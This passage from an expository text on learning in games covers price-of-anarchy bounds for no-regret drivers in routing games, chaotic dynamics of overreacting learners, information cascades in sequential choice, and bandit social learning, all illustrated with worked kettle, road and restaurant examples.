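It is easy to check. With $y=1$, the right side exceeds the left by $(z-1)(z-2)/3$, which is negative only for $z$ strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. With $y\ge2$, the gap is smallest at $z=3y/2$, where it equals $y(11y/12-1)$ and is positive. Multiplying the inequality by $a$ takes care of the part of the delay that depends on traffic. The constant part is simpler, because $by$ cannot exceed $\tfrac53by+\tfrac13bz$ when $b$ is not negative. Adding up all the roads shows that the game is $(\tfrac53,\tfrac13)$-smooth, and the bound is

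$$\frac{5/3}{1-1/3}=\frac{5}{2}.$$

When there are many tiny drivers instead, a driver who switches routes adds almost nothing to the traffic, so $yz$ replaces $y(z+1)$. Since $(y-z/2)^2$ is never negative, $yz\le y^2+\tfrac14z^2$. The game is therefore $(1,\tfrac14)$-smooth, which gives a bound of 4/3, and Pigou's example reaches it. The bound also holds for drivers whose routes never settle, as long as their regret vanishes.

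No smaller number than 5/2 works for whole cars. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias devised a game in which three drivers share six roads, and the delay on each road, in minutes, is the number of cars:

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| Driver 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| Driver 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If everyone takes the short route, each trip takes 2 minutes. If everyone takes the long one, every A road carries two cars and every B road carries one, so each trip takes 5 minutes. A driver who then switched alone would be the third car on an A road and the second on a B road, so the trip would still take 5 minutes. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio is 5/2.

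### Where the extension fails

Some price-of-anarchy bounds do not carry over to learning players, because their proofs use the equilibrium condition in ways that smoothness proofs do not. For example, when each driver picks one of several parallel roads with affine delays, the bound is 4/3 for equilibria in which no driver randomises. A smoothness bound cannot be that low, because it must also cover equilibria in which drivers randomise, and the ratio is already 3/2 when two drivers choose at random between two identical roads.

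The objective also has to be the sum of the costs, or something no larger than that sum. Blum and colleagues study the parallel links of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, where the objective is the load on the busiest link. With two links, learning players have the same worst ratio as equilibrium players, 3/2. With $n$ links, the ratio for learning players grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, far faster than at equilibrium. For example, suppose 100 agents use 100 links. Each day ten agents crowd onto one link and the other ninety have a link each, and the crowd and its link keep changing. Each agent is rarely in the crowd, so the average delay is only 1.9. An agent who stayed on one link would average 1.99, so nobody has regret, but every day the busiest link carries ten times the load it has to.

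A further assumption, which Tardos calls critical in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queueing Systems*, is that each day starts afresh. This is reasonable for the morning rush hour, since yesterday's traffic jam has cleared by today, but wrong for internet packets that have to queue again when a server drops them. In an example from her work with Jason Gaitonde, two senders each receive a new packet in 51 percent of rounds. One server always succeeds, the other succeeds 47 percent of the time, and each handles one packet per round. If both senders always use the good server, each gets half of its capacity, and both backlogs grow without end. Neither sender has regret, since the other server would have cleared a packet in only 47 percent of rounds. But if one sender used the weak server for a tenth of its packets, the other's queue would clear, which would free the good server for both.

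Regret does not measure how a choice affects later rounds, because it changes that choice while holding the rest of the history fixed. Tardos and Gaitonde proved that backlogs stay bounded under low-regret learning if the servers have more than twice the capacity that a coordinated system would need. If senders plan for the long run, the servers need only about 1.6 times the capacity of the coordinated system.

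### What these players learn

Players in this account learn how to respond to one another. A driver, for example, learns by repetition which road is quick given what the other drivers do. Players usually don't have to try a road to find out how good it is, because in the standard version each player learns the cost of every option after every round, including the ones it didn't choose, as if from a traffic report.

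Some versions do not assume that players have full information. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* describes how to convert a method that needs full information into one that keeps regret small when players, like drivers, see only the cost of the option they chose. Such a method has to try every option now and then, because a player cannot be sure of low regret against an option it has never tested. The price of total anarchy assumes that this exploration succeeds.

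The definition of regret also compares actual costs, whatever the player believes. A driver who wrongly thinks a side street is slow and never tries it may have high regret without knowing it. The last term of the bound above then allows for a higher social cost, but the bound does not explain why the driver never found out. This account does not cover the kettle customers, who each buy only once.

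### The price and the value of learning

The bound of 5/2 applies to both equilibrium and learning across a whole class of games, but in a single game their social costs can differ a lot. Monnot and Piliouras measure the gap with two ratios. The *price of learning* is the social cost of the worst coarse correlated equilibrium divided by that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The *value of learning* is the social cost of the best Nash equilibrium divided by that of the best coarse correlated equilibrium. Both are at least 1, because every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

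One of their games fits two drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge every morning. If one pushes ahead and the other yields, the first loses nothing and the second, who has to let a whole queue through, loses 9 minutes. If both yield, they lose 1 minute each, and if both push, they lose 10 each. In the best Nash equilibria, one driver always yields, for a total of 9 minutes a day. Suppose instead that the drivers repeat a three-day cycle in which one pushes on the first day, the other pushes on the second, and both yield on the third. The total falls to an average of 20/3 minutes a day. Each driver loses 10 minutes per cycle. If the other driver's moves stayed the same, always pushing would also lose 10 minutes and always yielding would lose 11, so neither driver has regret. The value of learning here is 9 divided by 20/3, or 1.35.

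With heavier losses, the value of learning in the same game can get arbitrarily close to 3/2. Monnot and Piliouras conjecture that it never exceeds 3/2 in games with two players and two options each. The price of learning in such games is at most 2. If one player has a third option, both ratios can be arbitrarily large. Large ratios seem to be rare, though. In millions of randomly generated small games, both ratios were usually 1, and higher values quickly became less common. Games with a high value of learning tended to have a low price of learning, and vice versa.

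### Worst cases that learners leave

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the framework misdescribes what learning players do. One of their objections concerns the equilibria that make the bounds tight. For example, all three drivers taking their long routes is an equilibrium only because each driver is exactly indifferent between the two routes. If two of the drivers take their long routes with probabilities $q$ and $r$, the third driver's short route is quicker by $4-2q-2r$ minutes. This difference is zero if both are certain to take their long routes and positive otherwise, so any chance that one driver takes the short route gives the others a reason to do the same.

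Piliouras and colleagues prove this in general terms. Congestion games have a *potential*, a single number that falls whenever a driver switches to a quicker route, and gradual learning lowers it. In the three-driver game, the potential is highest at the bad equilibrium. In another textbook game, with four players, where the ratio also reaches 5/2, the bad equilibrium is like a mountain pass. Play that comes near it slows down, then moves away towards the optimum. In both games almost no starting point leads to the bad equilibrium. Changing the costs slightly can make it stable, but the set of starting points that lead there is still tiny.

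The upper bound still holds, but drivers who learn gradually will usually do better than 5/2 in these games, so the bound is a poor forecast of their results. Piliouras and colleagues construct learning methods whose regret vanishes as fast as possible even though every player, in every round, picks an option that is worse than another one whatever the others do. Low regret therefore does not guarantee sensible choices, though the smoothness bound applies to these players too.

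They also think "approximately optimal" is too generous a label for outcomes within the bound. Suppose all $N$ cars take the same one of two identical roads, where the delay in minutes equals the number of cars on the road. Each car then needs $N$ minutes instead of $N/2$, a factor of 2, which is within the 5/2 bound. Yet any driver could guarantee an average of about $N/2$ minutes by tossing a coin, even if all the others coordinated to delay that driver. Players with low regret could not stay in such an outcome for long, so the complaint applies to the ratio as a standard of quality and does not affect the theorem about learning.

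### Costs such as $2x-1$

The affine proof requires $b \ge 0$. Piliouras and colleagues object that ordinary costs can violate this condition. Suppose a machine takes one second to do a task and one more to reset between tasks. Then $x$ tasks take $2x-1$ seconds, so $b=-1$, yet the cost is positive and increasing for all $x \ge 1$. Curves fitted to data often have negative coefficients too.

Once such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players and two options. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes 1 minute for one car and 100 minutes for two, so that its delay is $99x-98$. It is an equilibrium for each driver to choose by tossing a coin. The average trip then takes 50.5 minutes, against 1 minute if they use different roads, and the ratio grows without limit as the two-car delay increases. With a delay of $2x-1$, a road takes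 1 second for one car and 3 seconds for two, and the ratio is only 2.

The requirement that $b\ge0$ keeps a straight line from behaving like a steep curve. For whole cars, a delay that jumps from 1 to 100 when a second car arrives is as steep as $x^{6.6}$, and steep delays produce high ratios under the classical theory as well. For roads the condition is natural, because $b$ is the time the trip takes when there is hardly any traffic. For machines and fitted curves it has to be checked, because the theorem that gives 5/2 depends on it.

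The coin-tossing equilibrium is also unstable. Learners who start almost anywhere else end up on different roads, and Piliouras and colleagues show that the average over starting points equals the optimum. This does not hold in general. In a second family of games, they make even the average as bad as they like by subtracting a constant from the costs, which leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. The ordinary ratio can also change when the players' behaviour does not, as Shilov and colleagues complained.

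### Learners who overreact

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population that chooses between two roads, each with a delay proportional to its traffic, and learns by multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. The price of anarchy of every such game is exactly 1, because the equilibrium is also the optimum.

Let the roads be identical and let $x$ be the share of drivers on the first one. Each day the odds that a driver takes it are multiplied by

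$$e^{-a(x^p-(1-x)^p)},$$

where $p$ is the power with which delay grows, here 1, and $a$ measures how strongly drivers react. It is roughly the learning rate times the $p$-th power of the total traffic. When $a$ is below 4, the drivers converge on an even split. Above 4 they overshoot. At $a=5.5$, for example, play settles into a cycle in which 90 percent take the first road one day, find it jammed, and 90 percent take the second road the next. The total delay is 1.64 times the optimum, and it approaches 2 as $a$ grows. If the roads differ in speed and $a$ is large, the daily traffic becomes chaotic: there are endlessly many starting points whose paths come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, over and over.

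These daily swings don't show up in average traffic, because over many days each road carries exactly its equilibrium share, but they do show up in regret. If a road that carries everyone has a delay of 1, drivers in the 90-to-10 cycle average a delay of 0.82 a day, while a driver who always took the same road would average 0.5. Chotibut and colleagues prove that average regret is proportional to the mean squared distance from equilibrium, so it is positive whenever play keeps fluctuating. This does not violate the smoothness bound, which assumes that average regret goes to zero.

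Piliouras and colleagues extended the result to delays that grow with the $p$-th power of traffic. The even split becomes unstable once $a$ exceeds $2^{p+1}/p$, and as $a$ grows the average cost approaches $2^p$ times the optimum. The static worst case for such delays grows only like $p/\ln p$. With $p=4$, the static limit is 2.15 and the learning limit is 16. Most of this increase comes just past the threshold of $a=8$, where their formulas give a cycle that puts 97 percent of drivers on one road each day, at about 14 times the optimal cost.

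One solution is for drivers to react less. When their learning rate is below the threshold, drivers who start near the even split return to it, and a learning rate that shrinks over time eventually falls below any threshold. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that in routing games with many drivers who each add little traffic, low regret brings the traffic close to equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the regret bounds and on the steepest slope of any delay function.

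Piliouras and colleagues answer that the right learning rate depends on the total traffic and on $p$, which no driver knows, and that selfish drivers will not coordinate on it. If the rate instead shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the time to convergence grows at least like $m^{2p}$ for $m$ routes. With ten routes and $p=4$, that is 100 million rounds, or about 270,000 years of daily commuting. Chotibut and colleagues add that if traffic grows slowly in the meantime, the fluctuations never end.

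Whether the objection holds on real roads depends on how strongly people react to the previous day's delay. It assumes that the whole population adjusts its odds of choosing each road together, every day, by an amount that grows with the delay. In the Singapore data, nearly all the students who kept to one means of transport also kept to one route. That looks nothing like a city swinging between two roads, but the data cover only four days, and many of these students took buses and trains.

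## Failure because private information stays hidden

A driver who commutes every day can learn from her own trips, but someone who buys a kettle once has to learn from other people. Often she sees only what they chose, not what they knew or how satisfied they were. A group that learns this way can choose wrongly even though its members together have enough information to choose well.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently described this failure. In both models, people choose one after another. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence about the right choice that may be misleading. Each also sees every earlier choice, but not the signals behind those choices or how the choices turned out. Everyone reasons correctly from the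 evidence they have.

Banerjee gives the example of 100 people who choose between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private signal. All the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first one's signal, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51 percent and goes to A. She would have gone to A whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All 100 people eat at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, everyone after her would have gone to B.

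### When copying starts

Suppose the website selling the two kettles, now a red one and a blue one, removes its reviews and shows only what each earlier customer bought. Each kettle is equally likely to be better. Every customer has a tip from a different friend, and each tip is right 70 percent of the time. A customer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, as in the 1992 model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

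The first customer follows her tip, so the second can tell what that tip was. If his own tip agrees, he buys the same kettle. If not, the two tips cancel and he tosses a coin.

If the first two customers bought different kettles, the second must have had a tip for the one he bought, because otherwise he would have bought the same one as the first. The third customer therefore knows that their tips cancel, so she is in the same position as the first.

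If the first two customers both buy the red kettle, the third buys red whatever her tip. After the first buys red, the second does too if his tip favours red, or if it favours blue and the coin lands on red. The probability of two red purchases is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595 if red is better and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195 if blue is better, which makes them 3.05 times as likely if red is better. A tip for blue is only 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if blue is better, so it cannot outweigh the two purchases.

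The fourth customer knows this, so he learns nothing from the third purchase. Like her, he has only the first two purchases and his own tip to go on, so he buys red too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and it would continue for a million customers even if nearly all their tips favoured blue.

### The chance of a wrong cascade

After two customers, there is a 59.5 percent chance of a cascade on the better kettle and a 19.5 percent chance of one on the worse kettle. In the remaining 21 percent of cases the process starts again, with the same odds for the next pair. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten customers is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04 percent. The eventual chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 percent. For tips that are right with probability $p$, it is

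$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

The next table compares this with the chance of error for a customer who uses only her own tip. The last column shows what share of the gap between her accuracy and perfect accuracy the late customers close by watching others.

| Tips that are right | Wrong with own tip only | Wrong in a cascade | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43.4% | 4% |
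| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 8% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 40% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their 2021 survey that the share never reaches one half, no matter how accurate the signals are. Watching others helps least when each person knows little, which is when people would gain most from pooling what they know.

Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers. If the better kettle pleases ten more buyers in every hundred than the other, then out of 1,000 customers, on average about 25 fewer are pleased than if everyone had bought the better one.

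### What a planner would need

A planner who could see all the tips would only have to pool them. A majority of 25 such tips is right about 98 percent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as more tips arrive. Nobody has to test a kettle to find out which is better, so the loss arises only because purchases stop revealing the tips.

Customers can sometimes reveal their private information without making themselves worse off. A customer whose evidence is evenly balanced does as well by following her own tip as by tossing a coin. If all such customers followed their tips, two matching purchases would always reflect two matching tips, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 24.7 to 15.5 percent. But a self-interested customer has no reason to prefer following her tip, even though doing so would tell later customers more.

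Going further requires some customers to make a sacrifice. A planner who could not see the tips might tell the first few dozen customers to follow their own. Some of them would then buy a kettle that earlier purchases gave them reason to doubt, and later customers would benefit. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

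A little communication can also be enough for people to learn which option is better. In *Social Learning with Questions*, Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018) let each person ask the previous one a single yes-or-no question. In a red cascade, people use the answers to pass along whether several tips in a row have favoured red, which happens more often if red is better. If no such run appears for long enough, someone has good reason to buy blue. With suitable questions, the chance of a wrong choice falls to zero as the line grows. But the scheme relies on people asking questions whose answers help only those behind them.

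The range of choices also affects learning. If customers could announce exactly how likely they thought it was that red was better, each announcement would reveal the tip behind it, and no cascade would form. But adding one option can make learning worse. In an example from the 2021 survey, people state an estimate of 0 or 1 for a quantity that is either 0 or 1, and they lose the square of their error. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, the first person expects to lose 0.3 by following her signal. If she may also answer ½, she expects to lose only 0.25 by doing so, and she answers ½ whatever her signal. Everyone after her does the same, and nobody learns anything. With five evenly spaced answers, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

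### Small amounts of public information

A thousand purchases in a cascade are no stronger evidence than the two that started it. If a magazine then publishes a test that favours blue and is as reliable as one tip, the odds on red fall from 3.05 to 1.31. A tip for blue now outweighs those odds, so the next customer follows her own tip and the cascade ends.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how much such releases help when signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without any public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. If on average one signal in a thousand becomes public, the probability rises to 0.86, and if ten do, it rises to 0.98.

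Public information can also do harm if it comes too early. Suppose that, before anyone has bought a kettle, the magazine publishes a test that is right 71 percent of the time. Every customer then trusts the test over her own tip and is right 71 percent of the time, whereas late customers would have been right 75 percent of the time without the test. The same thing happens if the first customer's friend is known to be slightly more reliable than the other customers' friends, because everyone copies the first customer. According to the 2021 survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits the influence of the most respected members.

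### Bounded and unbounded signals

In the kettle example every tip is equally strong, so two matching purchases outweigh any one of them. Real evidence varies in strength. Smith and Sørensen (2000) analysed this general case in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, and their best-known result depends on how strong a signal can be. Signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how sure any one of them can make a person who has no other evidence. They are *unbounded* if a signal can bring a person arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction, even if such signals are rare.

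Suppose each friend gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Scores near 1 are more common if red is better, and scores near 0 if blue is. If the probability density of the score is ½ + $s$ when red is better and 3/2 − $s$ when blue is, a score of 1 is only three times as likely when red is better as when blue is. No score can make a customer more than 75 percent sure, so these signals are bounded. If the densities are 2$s$ and 2 − 2$s$ instead, a customer with a score of 0.99 can be 99 percent sure that red is better, and scores closer to 1 make her surer still, so these signals are unbounded.

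With bounded signals, the group may settle on the worse option for good. Once earlier choices provide stronger evidence than any one person's signal could, everyone ignores their own signal. In some cases the group never reaches that point, so each person still has a small chance of going against the crowd. But this chance can shrink so fast that, from some point on, nobody does. The 2021 survey calls this a limit cascade, and in practice it looks the same as an ordinary cascade.

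With unbounded signals, the group eventually settles on the better option with probability 1. The belief that others' choices support cannot stop at a level short of certainty, such as 90 percent for red. If it did, each new customer would buy blue with some fixed probability, which would be higher if blue were better. After enough purchases, customers could work out the truth from how often blue came up, so the belief would not stay at 90 percent.

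No data set could settle whether signals are bounded, since extremely rare signals look the same as signals that never occur. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore treat the choice of assumption as largely one of convenience. They also note that if a signal costs even a little to obtain, people eventually stop obtaining signals, and learning stops whether or not signals are bounded.

Smith and Sørensen found another way learning can fail when people have different preferences. The group's belief can settle at a point where past choices are not decisive for anyone. People then keep splitting between the two options without copying each other, but the split would be the same whichever state of the world were true, so watching more choices adds no information.

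### Who sees whom

Few people see everything that others have done before them. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, working paper 2008, journal version 2011) models people who each see a possibly random set of earlier choices. People know whose choices they see, but not what everyone else can see.

Learning fails in a network if infinitely many people have only their own signals and what they learn from a fixed group of earlier people. If everybody sees only the first ten customers, for instance, each person's information stays limited however long the line gets. Acemoglu and colleagues call such a group excessively influential. If no group is excessively influential and signals are unbounded, the probability that a person chooses correctly approaches 1 as the line grows.

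The proof relies on people improving on the choices they see. Someone who sees just one earlier customer can do as well as that customer by copying her, and can do better by choosing differently when a strong enough signal contradicts her choice. As long as mistakes remain common, the gain at each step stays above some minimum, so the gains add up along a chain of observers. Well-known people may slow learning, but they do not stop it if people also see others, because rational observers allow for everyone seeing the same celebrities.

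With bounded signals, learning fails in most of the common networks, including the one where everyone sees every earlier choice. But some random networks succeed because a few people see very little. A customer who sees no earlier purchases relies on her own tip, so her purchase adds information for those who see more.

Groups also lose information when people can't tell whether their neighbours' views are independent. Two friends who recommend the same kettle may both have copied a third person you cannot see. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, show that this happens when people see several neighbours but not the earlier people those neighbours have in common. They measure the loss by how many independent signals would make a person as accurate as the network does.

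### How much the group loses, and how fast it learns

Whether a group eventually learns is a crude test. It doesn't distinguish a group whose late members are wrong 6 percent of the time from one whose late members are wrong 43 percent of the time, and it doesn't count the mistakes made before a group learns the truth.

When signals are bounded, late choosers are right at least as often as a person who acts on the strongest possible signal. This is because people start ignoring their own signals only when the earlier choices are at least as convincing as that signal. The limit holds even if few people ever receive a signal that strong. If the strongest score can make a customer 75 percent sure, late customers are right at least 75 percent of the time. With identical 70 percent tips, the limit is 70 percent, and late choosers are actually right 75.3 percent of the time.

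When signals are unbounded, the question is how fast the group learns. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. In the example with densities 2$s$ and 2 − 2$s$, the group is certain to learn, but this expected number is infinite.

Suppose everyone so far has bought red, and let $c$ be the probability that red is nevertheless the worse kettle. The next customer buys red unless her score is below $c$. She does so with probability $1-c^2$ if red is better and $(1-c)^2$ if blue is. One more red purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the crowd is wrong by $(1-c)/(1+c)$, which is the same as adding 2 to $1/c$. Since $c$ starts at ½, it is $1/(2k)$ when customer $k$ arrives. The chance that the first $n$ customers all buy the worse kettle is then

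$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{2k}\Big)^2\approx\frac{1}{\pi n}.$$

This falls to zero, so every such run ends. But the sum of $1/n$ over all $n$ is infinite, so the expected number of customers who choose wrongly is also infinite.

Although the expected total is infinite, these opening runs account for an average of only four or five wrong purchases among the first million customers. If tips were right 70 percent of the time, cascades would cause about 247,000. Rosenberg and Vieille's test classes both groups as inefficient, so it is more useful for describing how errors accumulate in the very long run than for measuring the loss in a group of ordinary size.

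Their exact condition, for signals that treat the two options symmetrically, is that

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{F(x)}\,dx$$

is finite, where $F(x)$ is the probability that a person's own signal leaves at most a probability $x$ that red is better. If a crowd is wrongly convinced that red is better, and puts the chance of error at $x$, about $1/F(x)$ people have to pass before one arrives with a signal strong enough to break ranks. In the example, $F(x)=x$ and the integral is infinite. It is finite if $F(x)$ behaves like $\sqrt{x}$ near zero, because strong signals are then much more common. Rosenberg and Vieille also prove that the answer is the same whether people see every earlier choice or only the last one.

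The condition is hard to meet. For example, it fails when signals follow a bell curve whose centre depends on which option is better, a standard assumption in economics. If everyone's signals were public, the chance of error would fall exponentially and the total number of mistakes would be finite, as long as the signals were informative.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, ask whether a planner who cannot see the signals could close this gap. The planner decides how much each person learns about earlier choices and may offer money for choosing a particular option. For a broad class of unbounded signals, they prove that if learning is inefficient without help, no disclosure policy makes it efficient. More precise information about past choices lowers the current person's risk of error, but she also relies on it more, so her choice reveals less about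 her own signal.

Subsidies have a similar problem. A subsidy for going against the crowd makes people give more weight to their own signals. But when someone follows the crowd despite the subsidy, the crowd looks even more likely to be right, so the next subsidy has to be larger. To make learning efficient, the planner has to keep offering subsidies forever, with amounts that approach the full value of a right choice, so the total offered is infinite.

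The actual payments can be arbitrarily small, because hardly anyone accepts an offer to go against a crowd that is almost certainly right. The result is therefore less discouraging for a planner who only has to cover expected payments than for one who must set aside money for every offer. It also shows that the loss comes from people choosing what is best for themselves, since a planner who could dictate how strong a signal each person needs before leaving the crowd would achieve efficient learning with the same signals and the same two options.

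### Evidence from experiments

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) describes a classroom version of the model. An urn holds three balls, and it is equally likely that two are blue and one yellow or that two are yellow and one blue. Students come forward one at a time, draw a ball without showing it to the class, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. After two announcements of blue, a third student who draws yellow should still say blue, because two blue draws and one yellow make a blue majority twice as likely as a yellow one. If students whose evidence is balanced follow their own draw, the class ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five.

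According to Peres and colleagues, most participants in laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt (1997) behaved as the theory predicts, but many did not. Those who deviated often relied mainly or entirely on their own draw and disregarded what others had announced. In a study cited in the 2021 survey, traders from the Chicago Board of Trade copied others' incorrect choices instead of using their own signals.

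The cause is harder to isolate outside experiments. The survey mentions patients who refuse good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. This fits the model well, since patients can see a refusal but not the reason for it. When researchers ran several separate copies of an online music market, in which people could see what others had downloaded, the same songs ranked very differently in each. Giving too much weight to early choices would produce this result, but people may also enjoy listening to what others listen to. That preference is a payoff externality and does not require hidden information.

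People who ignore the crowd in experiments make more mistakes themselves but help everyone after them. Peres and colleagues worked out how many of them a group needs. They assume that the person in position $t$ follows only her own signal with some probability, and that nobody knows who has done so. If this probability stays constant, people keep making mistakes at a constant rate. If it falls too quickly, too few people reveal what they know, and a wrong cascade can last forever. The best probability is proportional to $1/t$, which makes the chance of error fall like $1/t$ as well.

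Under their formula, when tips are right 70 percent of the time, roughly the first 24 customers follow their own tips, and the thousandth does so with a probability of 2.4 percent. In the long run, customer $t$ errs with a probability of about $7/t$, or 0.7 percent for the thousandth customer, compared with 24.7 percent in a cascade. Almost all of the remaining errors come from customers who follow their own tips, which are wrong 30 percent of the time.

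## Failure because nobody explores

Suppose the website puts its reviews back, and the customers no longer get tips from friends. Everyone can see every earlier purchase and whether the buyer was pleased, so they all have the same information. The group can still settle on the worse kettle for good, because customers may stop buying the better one before it has enough reviews to show how good it is.

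Banihashem and colleagues study this situation in a model they call *Bandit Social Learning*. In it, $T$ agents arrive one at a time. Each agent sees the full history, picks one of two arms, gets a reward of 1 or 0, and leaves for good. Each arm has a fixed mean reward that nobody knows, and results from one arm carry no information about the other. Before the first agent arrives, each arm has $N_0$ reviews, perhaps from journalists or paid reviewers.

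### One review each

Suppose the better kettle pleases 60 percent of its buyers, the worse one pleases 50 percent, and each starts with one review. The probability that the better kettle gets a bad review and the worse one a good review, as in the original kettle story, is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Greedy customers then never try the better kettle again, and each of them is 10 percentage points less likely to be pleased. This event alone therefore lowers each customer's average chance of being pleased by 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, for ever.

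The group can also fail after other starts:

| Better kettle's first review | Worse kettle's first review | Probability of this start | Chance of settling on the worse kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Good | Good | 0.3 | between 0.15 and 0.31 |

When both first reviews are bad, customers choose at random until one of them leaves a good review. From then on, only the kettle that customer bought has an average review above 0, so everyone buys it. The worse kettle gets this first good review with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45.

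When both first reviews are good, the outcome follows from a rule proved in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026). Each kettle has a list of the reviews its buyers would give, in order. Greedy customers settle on the kettle whose running average over its list has the higher minimum. Suppose the red kettle's average never falls below 0.45, while the blue kettle's drops to 0.40 at some point. If customers buy blue often enough to reach that point, red looks better from then on and nobody buys blue again. If they never reach it, they have bought blue only a limited number of times, so the group still settles on red.

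Across all four starts, the group settles on the worse kettle a little over a third of the time, and the long-run loss is about 0.035 per customer.

### More reviews at the start

A single review is weak evidence, and this simple version of the failure becomes very unlikely when each kettle starts with more. With ten initial reviews each, the chance that all of the better kettle's reviews are bad is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

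The better kettle can also lose its customers after a less disastrous start. There is a 16.6 percent chance that at most four of its first ten buyers are pleased, which gives it an average of 0.4 or less. There is about a 48 percent chance that the worse kettle's average stays above 0.4 from its tenth review onwards. These events are independent because they concern different kettles, so about 8 percent of the time both happen and no later customer ever buys the better kettle.

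Banihashem and colleagues call an outcome an *n-sampling failure* if all but at most $n$ agents choose the worse arm. In a 0-sampling failure, the better arm gets no reviews at all beyond the initial ones. They prove that for greedy agents a 0-sampling failure has a probability of at least the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\;e^{-O(N_0\Delta^2)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two arms' means and $O(\cdot)$ stands for at most a constant multiple of what is in the brackets. The constants depend on how close the means are to 0 or 1.

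The exponential factor matters only when there are enough initial reviews to detect the gap. The average of $N_0$ reviews typically differs from the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. With a gap of $\Delta = 0.1$, $N_0\Delta^2$ reaches 1 at 100 reviews. Up to about 100 reviews, the guaranteed chance of failure is of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so a website that collects four times as many reviews before launch only halves it. With far more than 100, the initial reviews are usually enough to identify the better kettle.

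Researchers had long believed that greedy behaviour fails in general, but the known proofs covered special cases such as the one with a single review. The result also depends on the two kettles being unrelated. When agents know of some connection between the arms, greedy behaviour sometimes succeeds. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when it does for any finite set of possibilities.

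### Agents who are not exactly greedy

Few shoppers simply compare averages. Some distrust a product with a handful of reviews, some are drawn to it, and some pay more attention to recent reviews. To cover such habits, Banihashem and colleagues let each agent give an arm any score within the interval

$$\hat\mu\;\pm\;\sqrt{\eta/n},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\hat\mu$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n$ is its number of reviews. The agent then chooses the arm with the higher score. The number $\eta$ sets how far a score may stray from the evidence. With $\eta=1$, an agent may raise or lower an average by up to 0.2 if it rests on 25 reviews, and by up to 0.1 if it rests on 100. The interval contains the true mean with probability at least $1-2e^{-2\eta}$, which is 73 percent for $\eta=1$.

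Agents who keep to this interval are *η-confident*. A greedy agent has $\eta=0$. An optimist always uses the top of the interval and a pessimist the bottom. Optimism and pessimism can also describe people who like or dislike risk. An agent may be optimistic about one arm and pessimistic about the other, or choose at random when the two intervals overlap. Agents in the same sequence may behave differently.

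The main theorem covers all of them. Suppose both means lie between $c$ and $1-c$ for some constant $c$, and each arm starts with at least $64\eta/c^2+1/c$ reviews. Then a 0-sampling failure has a probability of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\eta}{N_0}}\;e^{-O(\eta+N_0\Delta^2)}.$$

Setting $\eta=0$ gives the result for greedy agents. The guaranteed minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as $\eta$ grows, but for any fixed $\eta$, the chance of failure does not fall to zero as the line gets longer.

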